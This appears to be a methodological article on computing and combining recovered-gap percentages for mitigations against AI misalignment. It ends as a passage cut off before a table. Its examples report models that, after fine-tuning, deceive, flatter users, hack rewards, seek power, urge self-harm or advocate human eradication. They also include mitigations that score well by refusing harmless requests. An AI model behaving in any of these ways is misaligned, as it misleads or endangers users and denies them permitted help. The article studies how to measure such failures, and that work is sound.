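# Combining recovered-gap percentages across failure types and tasks

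## The recovered-gap percentage and the single headline figure

A recovered-gap percentage measures how much a fix closes the gap between a misbehaving AI model and a better-behaved one. Suppose a language model agrees with a user's false belief in 60% of test conversations, a better-behaved model does so in 10%, and extra training brings the first model down to 15%. The training has removed 45 of the 50 percentage points between the two models, or 90% of the gap. Researchers like the measure because raw changes are hard to compare. A 10-point drop can remove most of one kind of misbehaviour but only a small part of another.

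The extra training in this example is a mitigation, a term that also covers prompt changes and direct edits to the model. The model that starts at 60% is the unmitigated model, which can be the model before the mitigation or the same model trained without it. The reference is the level that counts as full recovery, here 10%.

Most studies cover more than one kind of misbehaviour. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, has AI agents devise training methods against ten failure types, with three to five benchmarks for each (a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule). This gives at least thirty recovery figures, not counting the extra tests of whether a fix carries over to unfamiliar material. Most readers will remember one number, the headline figure, such as the 0.97 that *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen,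 Qiu and colleagues, uses to summarise its best result.

Emergent misalignment, a much-studied target for mitigations, is broad misbehaviour that appears after someone fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on narrowly harmful data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then told users to electrocute themselves and advocated human eradication in response to prompts unrelated to programming. Recovery figures suit such experiments well because researchers can compare the damaged model with an undamaged version of it.

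### The formula for one row

The percentage belongs to a row: one failure type, measured on one dataset with one set of prompts. Write *u* for the unmitigated model's rate of misbehaviour in that row, *m* for the mitigated model's rate and *r* for the reference rate. Then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{u - m}{u - r}$$

The denominator is the gap, and the numerator is the part of the gap that the mitigation removed. With the numbers above, (60 − 15)/(60 − 10) = 45/50, or 90%.

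All three rates have to come from the same test, scored in the same way, because a rate of misbehaviour depends on the scoring as well as the model. The grader is often another language model, which rates each answer on a scale, and the researchers choose a cut-off below which an answer counts as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues point out that changing the grader or the cut-off can shift the rate. If *u* comes from one paper and *r* from another, some of the apparent gap may be due to a difference between graders.

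The prompts are part of the row for a similar reason. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing benign data into the harmful data, later fine-tuning on examples of helpful and harmless behaviour, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples asking for the bad behaviour. Under all three, models could look aligned in the standard evaluation and still misbehave in contexts that resembled their original training data or, for inoculation, the inoculation prompt. A 100% recovery with the standard prompts would be accurate for that row, but it would not be evidence about another row with the same model and failure type whose prompts resemble the training data.

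Many benchmarks count good answers instead of bad ones, so that higher is better. The formula barely changes. If *s* is the score, with a subscript for the model it belongs to, recovery is

$$\frac{s_m - s_u}{s_r - s_u}$$

A misbehaviour rate of 60% is a good-behaviour score of 40%, so the example becomes (85 − 40)/(90 − 40), which is again 45/50. Converting rates to scores reverses the sign of both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio stays the same. Changing the scale multiplies both by the same factor, so the formula works as well on a judge's average marks out of 10 as on percentages.

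Chen and colleagues use the higher-is-better form, with a perfect score as the reference. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the same fraction as performance gap recovered (PGR) in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, for experiments where a weak model teaches a stronger one. There the weak teacher's performance replaces *u*, and the reference is the strong model trained on correct labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) writes PGR in terms of errors, where lower is better, which gives (*u* − *m*)/(*u* − *r*) with different letters.

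Domingues and colleagues use a fraction that looks like a recovery figure but measures how much harm fine-tuning added. They divide the increase in misbehaviour after fine-tuning by the largest increase possible. If misbehaviour rises from 10% to 60%, the increase is 50 of the 90 points available, or 0.56, where 1 is the worst attainable behaviour. Subtracting this value from 1 does not give a recovery figure, because the calculation does not include a mitigated model.

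### What the values mean

At 0%, the mitigated model misbehaves exactly as often as the unmitigated one. In weak-to-strong training, a student can score 0% by doing what its training data rewards. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the weak-to-strong experiments with open models, points out that a student that learns to imitate its teacher perfectly, flaws included, scores 0.

When the recovered-gap percentage is 100%, the mitigated model matches the reference, but it may still misbehave. If the reference rate is 10%, a fully recovered model still agrees with the user's false belief in one conversation out of ten, and a reader who sees only "100% recovered" cannot tell this.

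A negative value means that the mitigation made things worse, provided that the reference is better behaved than the unmitigated model. Chen and colleagues got a negative value after letting their agents train against a single benchmark for prompt injection, the failure in which a model obeys instructions that someone has hidden in a document or a tool's output. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but its recovered-gap percentages on two other prompt-injection benchmarks were 2.0% and −11.9%. Since the reference was a perfect score, the model's distance from perfection on the second of these grew by about 12%.

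Values above 100% mean that the mitigated model misbehaves less often than the reference. This can't happen when the reference is a perfect score, but it can when the reference is another model with faults of its own. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes a method for restoring a model's refusal of harmful requests after fine-tuning has weakened it, and its repaired models rejected some harmful prompts that the original, supposedly aligned model had let through by mistake. (It didn't always go so well: on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, the repaired models came close to the original level but in several cases never reached it.)

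A high value still deserves some suspicion, because the easiest way to stop a model complying with harmful requests is to make it refuse nearly everything. The recovery formula doesn't account for refusals of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues checked for over-refusal in their work on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the methods that failed this check closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. In the most extreme case, a model that failed answered only 6% of harmless prompts, when passing required 58%.

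All these readings assume that *u* is larger than *r*. If they are equal, the formula divides by zero. If *u* is smaller, the unmitigated model already behaves better than the reference and there is nothing to recover, but the formula still returns a number, with the wrong sign. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in that case.

### The choice of reference

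The recovered-gap percentage depends on which reference is chosen, even when the model's behaviour doesn't change. For the same drop from 60% to 15%, recovery is 45/60, or 75%, against a perfect score, where *r* is 0. It is 45/50, or 90%, against the better-behaved model at 10%, and 45/40, or 112.5%, against a worse-behaved model at 20%.

Published figures use both kinds of reference. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) measured emergent misalignment by comparing GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code with GPT-4o fine-tuned on secure code. They did this to isolate the effect of the insecure content, because any narrow fine-tuning can erode alignment a little. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 10, and the two models' average scores differed by 2.38 points. When they cut the learning rate (the size of each training step) to 0.03 times its default, the difference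 fell to 0.56 points. Dividing the reduction of 1.82 by the original 2.38 gives 76.5%, which they report as the share of misalignment eliminated.

Measuring against a perfect score of 10 instead of the secure-code model's score would have given a lower percentage, because the gap would have been larger. If the secure-code model scored 8 throughout (a number chosen for illustration), the gap to 10 would be 4.38 points, and the same improvement would recover about 42% of it. The 76.5% therefore isn't comparable with the 70.9% that Chen and colleagues measured against a perfect score, and it doesn't show that the first mitigation works slightly better. The tasks and models also differ, but the percentages wouldn't be comparable even if they were the same.

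Neither kind of reference is right in every case. A perfect score requires no second model and is the same for every study that uses the benchmark, but it may be unreachable. If the benchmark contains some faulty answers, or the judge sometimes marks a good reply as bad, even a flawless mitigation will recover less than 100% of the gap, and readers can't tell from the percentage how much of the shortfall is due to the mitigation.

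Using a better-behaved model as the reference sets a standard that some model has met, and it fits the practical question of whether a mitigation has undone a particular kind of damage. But the result depends on which model is chosen. If it is the version from before the harmful fine-tuning, the gap includes every side effect of fine-tuning, even those that harmless data would have caused. Using a version fine-tuned on harmless data removes the latter from the gap. If either reference behaves poorly, full recovery is easy to reach. The reference rate is also measured with sampling error, whereas a perfect score is fixed by definition.

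Rows with different kinds of reference should not go into the same average. Suppose misbehaviour falls from 60% to 15% in two rows, and the researchers score one against a perfect 0% and the other against a model at 10%. The recoveries are 75% and 90%. Their average, 82.5%, is not the recovery under either standard, although the behaviour in both rows is identical. If the study gives the underlying rates, a reader can easily recompute every row against one kind of reference. Multiplying by (*u* − *r*)/*u* converts a recovery scored against a better-behaved model into one scored against perfection, where *u* is the starting rate and *r* is the model's rate. In this example, 90% × 50/60 = 75%. A reader with only the percentages can't do this, and should keep the two groups of rows apart.

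### Two mitigations and four failure types

To illustrate the remaining difficulty, suppose a developer is choosing between two mitigations, A and B, for a model with four failure types. The definitions here follow Chen and colleagues. Sycophancy is deferring to a user's stated belief over the truth. Deception is stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. Reward hacking is exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user actually wants. Power seeking is taking covert or harmful actions to gain a gratuitous advantage.

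The developer tests each failure type on one dataset with one set of prompts, which makes four rows, and uses the same better-behaved model as the reference in every row. The table shows misbehaviour rates in percent, with each mitigation's recovery beside its rate.

| Failure type | Unmitigated rate | Reference rate | Rate with A | Recovery with A | Rate with B | Recovery with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
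| Sycophancy | 60 | 10 | 15 | 90% | 40 | 40% |
| Deception | 30 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 18 | 60% |
| Reward hacking | 25 | 5 | 22 | 15% | 15 | 50% |
| Power seeking | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0% | 4 | 40% |

Mitigation A recovers almost all of the gap for the most common failure type, half for deception, very little for reward hacking and none for power seeking. Mitigation B recovers between 40% and 60% for every failure type, and it recovers more than A for three of the four.

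The gaps also differ in size. Sycophancy has 50 points to recover and power seeking has 5, so a 40% recovery is 20 points for sycophancy and 2 for power seeking. Whether those 2 points matter less than the 20 depends on what the model does when it seeks power, which the table doesn't show.

A developer advertising A could truthfully quote 90% for one row. Two common ways of averaging all four rows seem more honest, but they rank A and B in opposite orders.

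The invented numbers are tidier than real ones, but the pattern is realistic. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and evaluated the results with both the usual single misalignment rate and separate measurements of eight behaviours. Of the 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical single rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on the scale where 1 is the worst attainable. The single rate showed fairly well how much behaviour had changed overall, but it showed poorly which behaviours had changed. The developer choosing between A and B needs to know both. The open questions are which single number, if any, describes mitigation A and whether A is better than B.

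## Break the results down by behaviour, dataset and prompt

The developer choosing between mitigations A and B needs a full table before choosing an average. It should have one row for each combination of failure type, dataset and prompt set, listing the unmitigated, mitigated and reference rates, the number of distinct prompts and the recovered-gap percentage. Recording this much detail is safer because rows can be merged later using their rates and counts, but they can't be recovered from a total alone.

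The published evidence on which divisions matter includes a few studies that measure recovery row by row, but most studies report only misbehaviour rates. Uneven rates don't imply uneven recovery, because a mitigation that halves every gap recovers 50% in every row, however much the starting rates differ. The rates still matter because they determine which rows have a gap to close.

### Behaviour

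The case for separating failure types is the strongest. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, recovery ranged from 26% to 96% across the ten types. EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues' benchmark for emergent misalignment, provides the most detailed evidence on the misbehaviour itself, but its figures measure damage from fine-tuning rather than recovery.

EMERGE covers eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. Its 3,202 test items, about 400 per behaviour, come from existing benchmarks. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) once on each of thirteen harmful datasets, such as insecure code and wrong medical, legal or financial advice. Each of the 104 resulting models answered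 every item ten times, and two other language models graded the answers. The researchers first removed test items on the same topic as the fine-tuning data, because a model that gives bad medical advice after being trained on it has only learned its task.

For twelve of the thirteen datasets they also trained a matched benign control, the same model fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers instead of harmful ones. The controls would also show the damage if fine-tuning on medical questions were enough to cause it, or if the test prompts provoked any model into misbehaving, but they showed almost none. On the four behaviours that graders score against a correct answer (deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy), the harmful datasets raised misbehaviour by 0.261 on average, while the controls changed it by −0.023. A control of this kind could also serve as the reference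 in a recovery table.

Those figures are on the headroom scale, the one described earlier on which 1 is the worst attainable behaviour. If *b* is the rate before fine-tuning and *f* the rate after it, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{f - b}{1 - b}$$

The choice of scale can change which row looks worst. Anti-human sentiment in Qwen3-8B rose by 23.5 percentage points from a base rate of zero, while deception in Gemma-4-31B rose by only 12.3 points. But Gemma-4-31B already deceived in about 70% of tests, so its increase took up a larger share of the remaining headroom, 0.425 compared with 0.235 for Qwen3-8B. Domingues and colleagues also publish the raw rates, so readers can see the effect of the scaling.

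Two models with similar overall scores can have quite different problems. The table compares Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on the headroom scale, averaged over the fine-tuning datasets.

| Behaviour | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.236 | 0.220 |
| Deception | 0.408 | 0.587 |
| Hallucination | 0.320 | 0.200 |
| Discrimination | 0.245 | 0.207 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.235 | 0.241 |
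| Sycophancy | 0.223 | 0.116 |
| Abusive content | 0.178 | 0.173 |
| Dangerous content | 0.172 | 0.083 |
| CBRN weapons | 0.036 | 0.035 |

The overall scores of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B differ by 0.016, but fine-tuning affected individual behaviours differently. It increased deception much more in Gemma-3-12B, and increased dangerous content and sycophancy about twice as much in Qwen3-8B. These increases are measured from each model's own starting rate, and after fine-tuning the two models deceived about equally often. The models' 95% intervals for deception and dangerous content are far apart, so the choice of test items probably doesn't explain those differences. If the reference is each model before fine-tuning, a mitigation that worked only on deception would have a much larger increase to remove in Gemma-3-12B.

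Coarse measurement can also hide a gap. Most studies of emergent misalignment use a single rate from eight open-ended questions. Two of the thirteen datasets, insecure code and misaligned answers to maths problems, scored 0.00 on those questions when averaged over the eight models. Yet insecure code had raised discrimination by 0.18 on the headroom scale, and the maths answers had raised deception by 0.31. Researchers who relied on the eight questions would have found almost nothing to recover in either case.

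The opposite mistake is to assume that a moderate overall rate reflects some of every kind of failure. A comment on Hao and Andrews's *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026) makes this point about earlier work that reported only aggregate rates. Some of the models were misaligned on narrow subjects such as gender roles, but readers who see the label "10%" will probably assume that the problem is broader.

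### Dataset and task

Two datasets for the same failure type can differ in topic or in the kind of request they contain, and these differences don't matter equally. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the two by crossing three topics, or "domains" (medicine, finance and sports), with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). Each of the twelve combinations had 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts. They fine-tuned a model on the harmful answers from one combination at a time, then measured its misbehaviour on all twelve and on 240 other prompts from 29 topics.

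Misbehaviour spread fairly evenly across topics but much less evenly across tasks. A model trained on harmful tutoring misbehaved most on other tutoring prompts, whatever the subject. Misbehaviour also transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because in both tasks the response can tell the user directly what to do. These results are for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the researchers found supporting evidence in a Llama and an OLMo model.

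They then repeated the test on artificial data, where they could directly set how similar the domains and tasks were. They trained a small model from scratch on sequences of meaningless tokens and designated one of two valid answers as the misaligned one. Changing the task sharply reduced the transfer, even between similar domains, but much of it remained when they changed the domain. This makes it less likely that the pattern is due to a quirk of medical or sports prompts.

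A developer with a limited budget therefore learns more from testing several tasks than from testing several topics. Three sycophancy datasets made up of requests for advice, one each on medicine, finance and sports, would miss a problem specific to summarisation.

Askin and colleagues also tested realignment as a mitigation, fine-tuning each misaligned model again on good answers from a single combination. Most combinations brought misbehaviour on the 240 varied prompts close to zero, regardless of the task that had caused it. They report rates rather than recovered-gap percentages, but if the reference also almost never misbehaves, a rate near zero means recovery near 100%.

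That result is an average over the 240 prompts, which are split evenly among the four tasks. If a realigned model still misbehaved on 10% of the summarisation prompts and on no others, its overall rate would be 2.5%, which someone could easily call near zero. The finding shows that realignment on one task carries over well to the others on average, but a developer would still want a separate rate for each task.

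*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is less encouraging about realignment. Its results depended strongly on the dataset's topic and the distribution of its answers. When the safe answers were about as long as the risky ones they replaced, further harmful training could misalign a realigned model again. This tests whether realignment lasts rather than how broadly it generalises, but both experiments bear on whether one realignment dataset can represent others. It is safest to give each realignment dataset its own rows.

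*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on recovery. A cue-induced bias is a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer because of something irrelevant in the prompt, such as a user remarking that the answer is probably C. The paper covers seven such biases in five model families, using multiple-choice questions.

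Their mitigation edits the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. For each bias, they separately averaged the activations from cases where the model gave in to the cue and cases where it resisted, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They subtracted a multiple of this direction from the activations while the model was answering. When testing on one dataset, they calculated the direction from the others, so a good result couldn't come from fitting the test questions.

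Recovery was the share of flipped answers that became correct again. A flipped answer is one that the model gets right without the cue and wrong with it, so this measure fits the formula for one row with *u* at 100% and *r* at 0%.

The Llama-3.1-8B experiments covered six biases on four datasets each, for 24 rows of results. At an edit strength of 0.5, recovery ranged from 16% to 45%. Subtracting a random direction instead never recovered more than 3%, so the edit's effect was specific to the bias in every row.

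Both extremes come from LogiQA, a dataset of logic questions. Recovery was 16% when the cue was an irrelevant argument for a wrong answer and 45% when it was an irrelevant but true fact. The widest difference in the study is therefore between biases, so the range is not evidence that recovery varies by dataset. A table broken down only by dataset or only by model would average these two results together.

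The strength of the edit also needs its own column. Gupta and colleagues used 0.5 for this breakdown, but they chose 0.1 for practical use on this model because they required it to keep at least 90% of the answers it already got right. Average recovery at 0.1 was 7.4%. The two settings are in effect different mitigations, and quoting the 45% from the 0.5 setting for the milder one would overstate its recovery several times.

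Even the 7.4% does not account for the correct answers that the edit spoiled. The model had 5,953 flipped answers and 6,733 that it had got right despite the cue, and it kept 96.4% of the latter after the edit. If the averages applied to the pooled answers, the edit would have corrected about 440 answers and spoiled about 240. This estimate is rough because the published percentages are averages over rows of different sizes, but it is a reason to record what happens to the prompts on which the model already behaved well.

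### Prompt

Researchers have disagreed about whether interleaving (mixing benign examples into harmful fine-tuning data) prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) investigated why, using the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5. No single property of the benign data explained the disagreement. Much of it came from the evaluation, because the standard benchmark uses short prompts and lengthening them substantially changed the measured misalignment in both models.

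This evidence concerns misbehaviour rates, but a change in either the unmitigated or the mitigated rate can change the recovery. Suppose the developer's sycophancy test contains equal numbers of short and long prompts. The unmitigated model agrees with the user's false belief in 70% of the short prompts and 50% of the long ones. Mitigation A reduces these rates to 10% and 20%, and the reference rate is 10% for both. The averages are still 60% unmitigated, 15% with A and 10% for the reference, but recovery is 60/60, or 100%, on short prompts and 30/40, or 75%, on long ones. Two teams testing A could therefore correctly report different recoveries if one used short prompts and the other used long ones.

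Prompt length didn't fully explain the disagreement about interleaving. The same study found a region of the model's activations that predicted whether a set of benign data would work, and rewriting the data to fall within that region substantially reduced misalignment in both models. A developer comparing two versions of interleaving should therefore keep the prompts fixed while changing the data, then repeat the comparison at another prompt length.

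The prompt's content matters as well as its length. In *ContextLift* (2026), interleaving left misbehaviour at 1.9% to 5.6%, but adding one sentence that hinted at the fine-tuning topic raised it to as much as 58.2%.

Prompts also differ in how much opportunity they give a model to misbehave. A model can answer a question about a risky financial decision with plausible but harmful advice, but it is hard to summarise a maths passage harmfully without writing nonsense. Askin and colleagues call this opportunity a prompt's emergent-misalignment surface. They had a language model label each prompt low, medium or high without seeing any responses, and prompts with higher labels tended to produce more misbehaviour after harmful fine-tuning.

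Adding prompts on which no model could misbehave reduces a mitigation's raw effect without changing its recovery. If the developer doubled the size of the sycophancy test by adding such prompts, the three rates would fall to 30%, 7.5% and 5%. Recovery would still be 90% (22.5/25), but the drop in misbehaviour would be 22.5 points instead of 45. The extra prompts would take time to run without improving the estimate of recovery. Labelling prompts in advance, as Askin and colleagues did, lets the developer identify these prompts without being influenced by the results.

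### How finely to divide

Each division leaves fewer prompts per row, which makes the percentages noisier. If the developer tests sycophancy on 400 prompts, the 90% recovery has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 4.5 points. Dividing those prompts into four equal rows raises the standard error to about 9 points in each. Two of these rows would then have to differ by roughly 25 points to exceed twice the standard error of that difference, the usual minimum for taking a difference seriously. Rows with smaller gaps need even more prompts to reach the same precision.

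These figures assume that each model's answers are an independent sample. When all three models answer the same prompts, a bootstrap is more suitable. The developer draws 400 prompts at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, recalculates the three rates and the recovery, and does this several hundred times. The interval is the middle 95% of the recovery values. Domingues and colleagues used 300 such draws.

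The bootstrap should resample prompts rather than individual responses. Hao and Andrews asked 48 questions 15 times each, giving 720 responses per model, and published bootstrap intervals by question category. If a category has, say, eight questions, the 15 repeats give a precise estimate for those eight but can't show how the model would behave on a ninth.

A minimum row size helps to prevent the worst cases. Domingues and colleagues removed items that overlapped with the fine-tuning topic, then left out any behaviour with fewer than 100 items remaining. For the science dataset, only 49 CBRN items remained, so that combination has no score. They calculated each behaviour's rate by pooling the items from all its sources instead of averaging the sources' rates. Abusive content draws on five sources, two with fewer than 20 items and two with more than 150, so averaging the five rates would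 have given the smallest sources too much influence. Their threshold of 100 is a convention for estimating a single rate. A recovered-gap percentage combines three rates, so it needs more prompts for the same precision.

Some of Gupta and colleagues' rows are smaller than that. On Llama-3.1-8B, the number of flipped answers per row ranges from 42 to 840. The 16% recovery comes from 110 answers and the 45% from 49. For a simple proportion *p* out of *n* cases, the standard error is

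$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which gives 3.5 points for the lower figure and 7.1 for the higher. The difference of 29 points is 3.7 times its own standard error. That would be convincing if someone had chosen the two rows in advance, but they are the lowest and highest of 24.

Even if every row had the same true recovery, about one in twenty would fall outside its 95% range by chance. A common correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of rows, which for 24 rows raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to about 3.1. If the true recovery in every row were 29.2%, the average at this strength, the 45% row would be 2.4 standard errors too high and the 16% row 3.0 too low, so neither would reach the corrected threshold.

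Agreement between rows is better evidence here than the highest or lowest result. Recovery reached 40% to 45% for two of the biases, the irrelevant fact and the user's suggested answer. A difference that recurs on several datasets is unlikely to be due to the particular questions in one of them. The developer can reasonably conclude that the edit works better on some biases than on others, and still doubt that it works worst on LogiQA.

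Domingues and colleagues handled the same problem by measuring how large a difference noise alone would produce. They scored the same fine-tuned model on different random draws of the test items. The overall scores typically differed by 0.009, but the largest difference on any one behaviour was about 0.07, because picking the largest of eight differences favours noisy ones. Among pairs of models with identical single rates, the median largest difference was 0.28, four times what noise produced. The developer can do the same by comparing a mitigation with itself on two random draws of prompts. If the best and worst rows differ by 20 points in that comparison, a 20-point difference between A and B in some row is little evidence of a real difference.

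None of these checks cover variation between training runs. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) also used single runs to compare interleaving settings. A second run with a different random seed might give a different recovery even on the same prompts. Repeating the training for a few rows would show how much recovery varies between runs.

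The sampling intervals also don't cover errors by the graders, which can be worse in some rows than in others. The two graders in EMERGE agreed closely on abusive, anti-human, dangerous and discriminatory answers, with scores above 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The score for sycophancy was 0.61. More prompts would narrow the sampling interval for the sycophancy row but wouldn't make its grades more reliable, so the developer should check a sample of those answers by hand.

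For the invented example, a sensible order is to divide the prompts by failure type, then task, then length, and to fix these divisions before looking at any results. Each failure type has 400 prompts, so two tasks and two lengths give it four rows of 100, or sixteen rows across all four failure types. Dividing each row again by three topics would leave about 33 prompts per row, too few to tell most differences from noise. If a row is still too small, the developer should pool its prompts with those of another row for the same failure type and recalculate the three rates. The developer should not pool across failure types, because that would bring back the problem the table is meant to solve.

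## Choose between the average of ratios and the ratio of averages

Two methods are commonly used to turn a table of rows into a headline figure. The average of ratios computes the recovered-gap percentage in each row, then averages the percentages. The ratio of averages first averages the unmitigated, mitigated and reference rates across all rows, then applies the recovery formula once. Either result could be called "average recovery", but the two can differ by more than 20 percentage points.

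### Both calculations for A and B

The developer's four original rows, one per failure type, are enough to show this. The table gives each gap and how many percentage points each mitigation removes from it.

| Failure type | Gap | Removed by A | Recovery with A | Removed by B | Recovery with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50 | 45 | 90% | 20 | 40% |
| Deception | 20 | 10 | 50% | 12 | 60% |
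| Reward hacking | 20 | 3 | 15% | 10 | 50% |
| Power seeking | 5 | 0 | 0% | 2 | 40% |
| Total | 95 | 58 | | 44 | |

The average of ratios for A is (90 + 50 + 15 + 0)/4, or 38.75%. For B it is (40 + 60 + 50 + 40)/4, or 47.5%.

The ratio of averages uses the mean rates, which are 30.25% unmitigated, 6.5% for the reference and 15.75% with A. Recovery with A is therefore (30.25 − 15.75)/(30.25 − 6.5), or 61.1%. The mean rate with B is 19.25%, so recovery with B is 46.3%. Dividing the totals in the table gives the same answers, 58/95 and 44/95, because the number of rows cancels.

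B leads by almost 9 points on the first calculation, but A leads by almost 15 on the second. B's figure hardly changes between the two, while A's changes by 22 points.

### Where the difference comes from

Write $g_i$ for the gap in row *i* and $R_i$ for the recovery there, so that the mitigation removes $g_i R_i$ points from that row. Then

$$\text{ratio of averages} = \frac{\sum_i g_i R_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

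The ratio of averages is also an average of the row percentages, but it weights each row by its share of the total gap. Sycophancy has 50 of the 95 points, so its weight is 52.6%. Deception and reward hacking each have a weight of 21.1%, and power seeking has 5.3%. The average of ratios gives every row a weight of 25%. A does best on sycophancy and worst on power seeking, so weighting by gap size raises its overall percentage.

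The size of the difference depends on the covariance of gap and recovery, which measures whether rows with larger gaps also tend to have higher recovery. To calculate it, multiply each row's distance from the mean gap by its distance from the mean recovery, then average the products. Covariance also equals the mean of $g_i R_i$ minus the product of the two means. Dividing by the mean gap and rearranging gives

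$$\text{ratio of averages} = \text{average of ratios} + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(g, R)}{\bar g}$$

where $\bar g$ is the mean gap. For A, the mean gap is 23.75 points and the mean recovery is 0.3875.

| Failure type | Gap minus mean gap | Recovery minus mean recovery | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 26.25 | 0.5125 | 13.45 |
| Deception | −3.75 | 0.1125 | −0.42 |
| Reward hacking | −3.75 | −0.2375 | 0.89 |
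| Power seeking | −18.75 | −0.3875 | 7.27 |

The products add up to 21.19, so the covariance is 21.19/4, or 5.30. Dividing by 23.75 gives 0.223, and 0.3875 + 0.223 is 0.611 after rounding, which matches the direct calculation. For B the covariance is slightly negative and the adjustment is −0.012. (Anyone checking this in a spreadsheet needs the population covariance, which divides by the number of rows. The sample version divides by one fewer and gives 0.297 for A.)

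The two averages agree when the covariance is zero, which happens when all the gaps are equal, when recovery is the same in every row, or when recovery has no linear relationship with gap size. They can differ by at most the standard deviation of the recoveries multiplied by the ratio of the gaps' standard deviation to their mean. In the example, that ratio is 0.69. A's recoveries have a standard deviation of 34.7 points, so its two figures could differ by up to 23.9 points, and the actual difference is close to that. B's recoveries have a standard deviation of 8.3 points, so its figures could differ by at most 5.7 points. A mitigation that works about equally well in every row will get a similar headline figure from both averages.

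### What each average measures

The average of ratios describes the typical proportional effect on a failure type. For a type picked at random from the four, the expected recovery with A is 38.75%. The ratio of averages is the share of all measured excess misbehaviour that the mitigation removed, which is 61.1% for A.

Counting responses gives the clearest argument for the ratio of averages. In 400 conversations, 100 from each test, the unmitigated model would misbehave in 121, the model with A in 63 and the model with B in 77. A prevents 14 more bad responses than B, but readers couldn't tell this from a headline figure that ranks B higher.

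The order given by the ratio of averages also doesn't depend on the reference, as long as both mitigations share the same one. Changing the reference changes the 95 points, which is the denominator for both, but not the 58 or the 44. The order given by the average of ratios can change with the reference. Suppose the reference model agreed with users' false beliefs in 40% of the sycophancy tests instead of 10%. Sycophancy recovery would become 225% for A and 100% for B, and the averages of ratios would become 72.5% for A and 62.5% for B, putting A ahead even though neither mitigation had changed.

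The main weakness of the ratio of averages is that its weights depend on the design of the tests. If three-quarters of the prompts in the sycophancy test were ones on which no model could misbehave, the gap there would fall from 50 points to 12.5, and the ratio of averages would be 42.2% for A and 50.4% for B. B would lead because of prompts that revealed nothing about either mitigation. The average of ratios would still be 38.75% for A and 47.5% for B.

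The average of ratios is therefore more suitable when test difficulty is arbitrary, or when a more common failure isn't necessarily more important. It avoids equating a point of sycophancy with a point of power seeking, but using it still involves a judgement about importance, because removing half of the sycophancy gap counts the same as removing half of the power-seeking gap.

It is also safer for comparing studies whose gaps differ. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) explains the danger using Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses in the total. In its example, one hospital has death rates of 60% and 20% in two groups of patients but 50% overall, because the first group is larger. Another hospital can have a higher death rate in both groups and a lower one overall if its mix of patients differs.

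The same can happen with recovery. Suppose one study finds that mitigation C recovers 80% of the sycophancy gap and 30% of the deception gap, and another finds that mitigation D recovers 90% and 40%. If the gaps are 50 and 10 points in C's study but 10 and 50 in D's, the ratio of averages is 71.7% for C and 48.3% for D, although D did better on both failure types. The average of ratios ranks them correctly, with 55% for C and 65% for D. This reversal can't happen between A and B because they share the same gaps, so if one of them had recovered more in every row, it would have scored higher on both averages.

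The main weakness of the average of ratios is its sensitivity to rows with small gaps. If the power-seeking rate with A fell by one point, which is four responses out of 400, the average of ratios would rise by 5 points. A one-point fall in sycophancy would raise it by only half a point. A one-point fall in any row would raise the ratio of averages by about 1.1 points. With gaps smaller than 5 points, the average of ratios can become too unstable to use.

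### A published case: defences against emergent misalignment

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* gives the rates needed to compute both averages. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets: code with hidden vulnerabilities, and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. They also fine-tuned it on a harmless version of each dataset, and those models can serve as the reference. Every model answered the same eight open-ended questions in three formats, for 24 prompts in total. A response counted as misaligned if GPT-4o-mini scored it below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, both out of 100.

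The table covers three of the defences. The persona vector defence adds a direction associated with evil responses to the model's activations during training, so the weights shift away from that trait to compensate. Interleaving here means adding randomly chosen benign examples equal to 5% of the harmful data. For inoculation prompting, the researchers replaced the usual system prompt during training with one that described the model as evil and malicious. The rates are percentages of misaligned responses, with the recovery in brackets.

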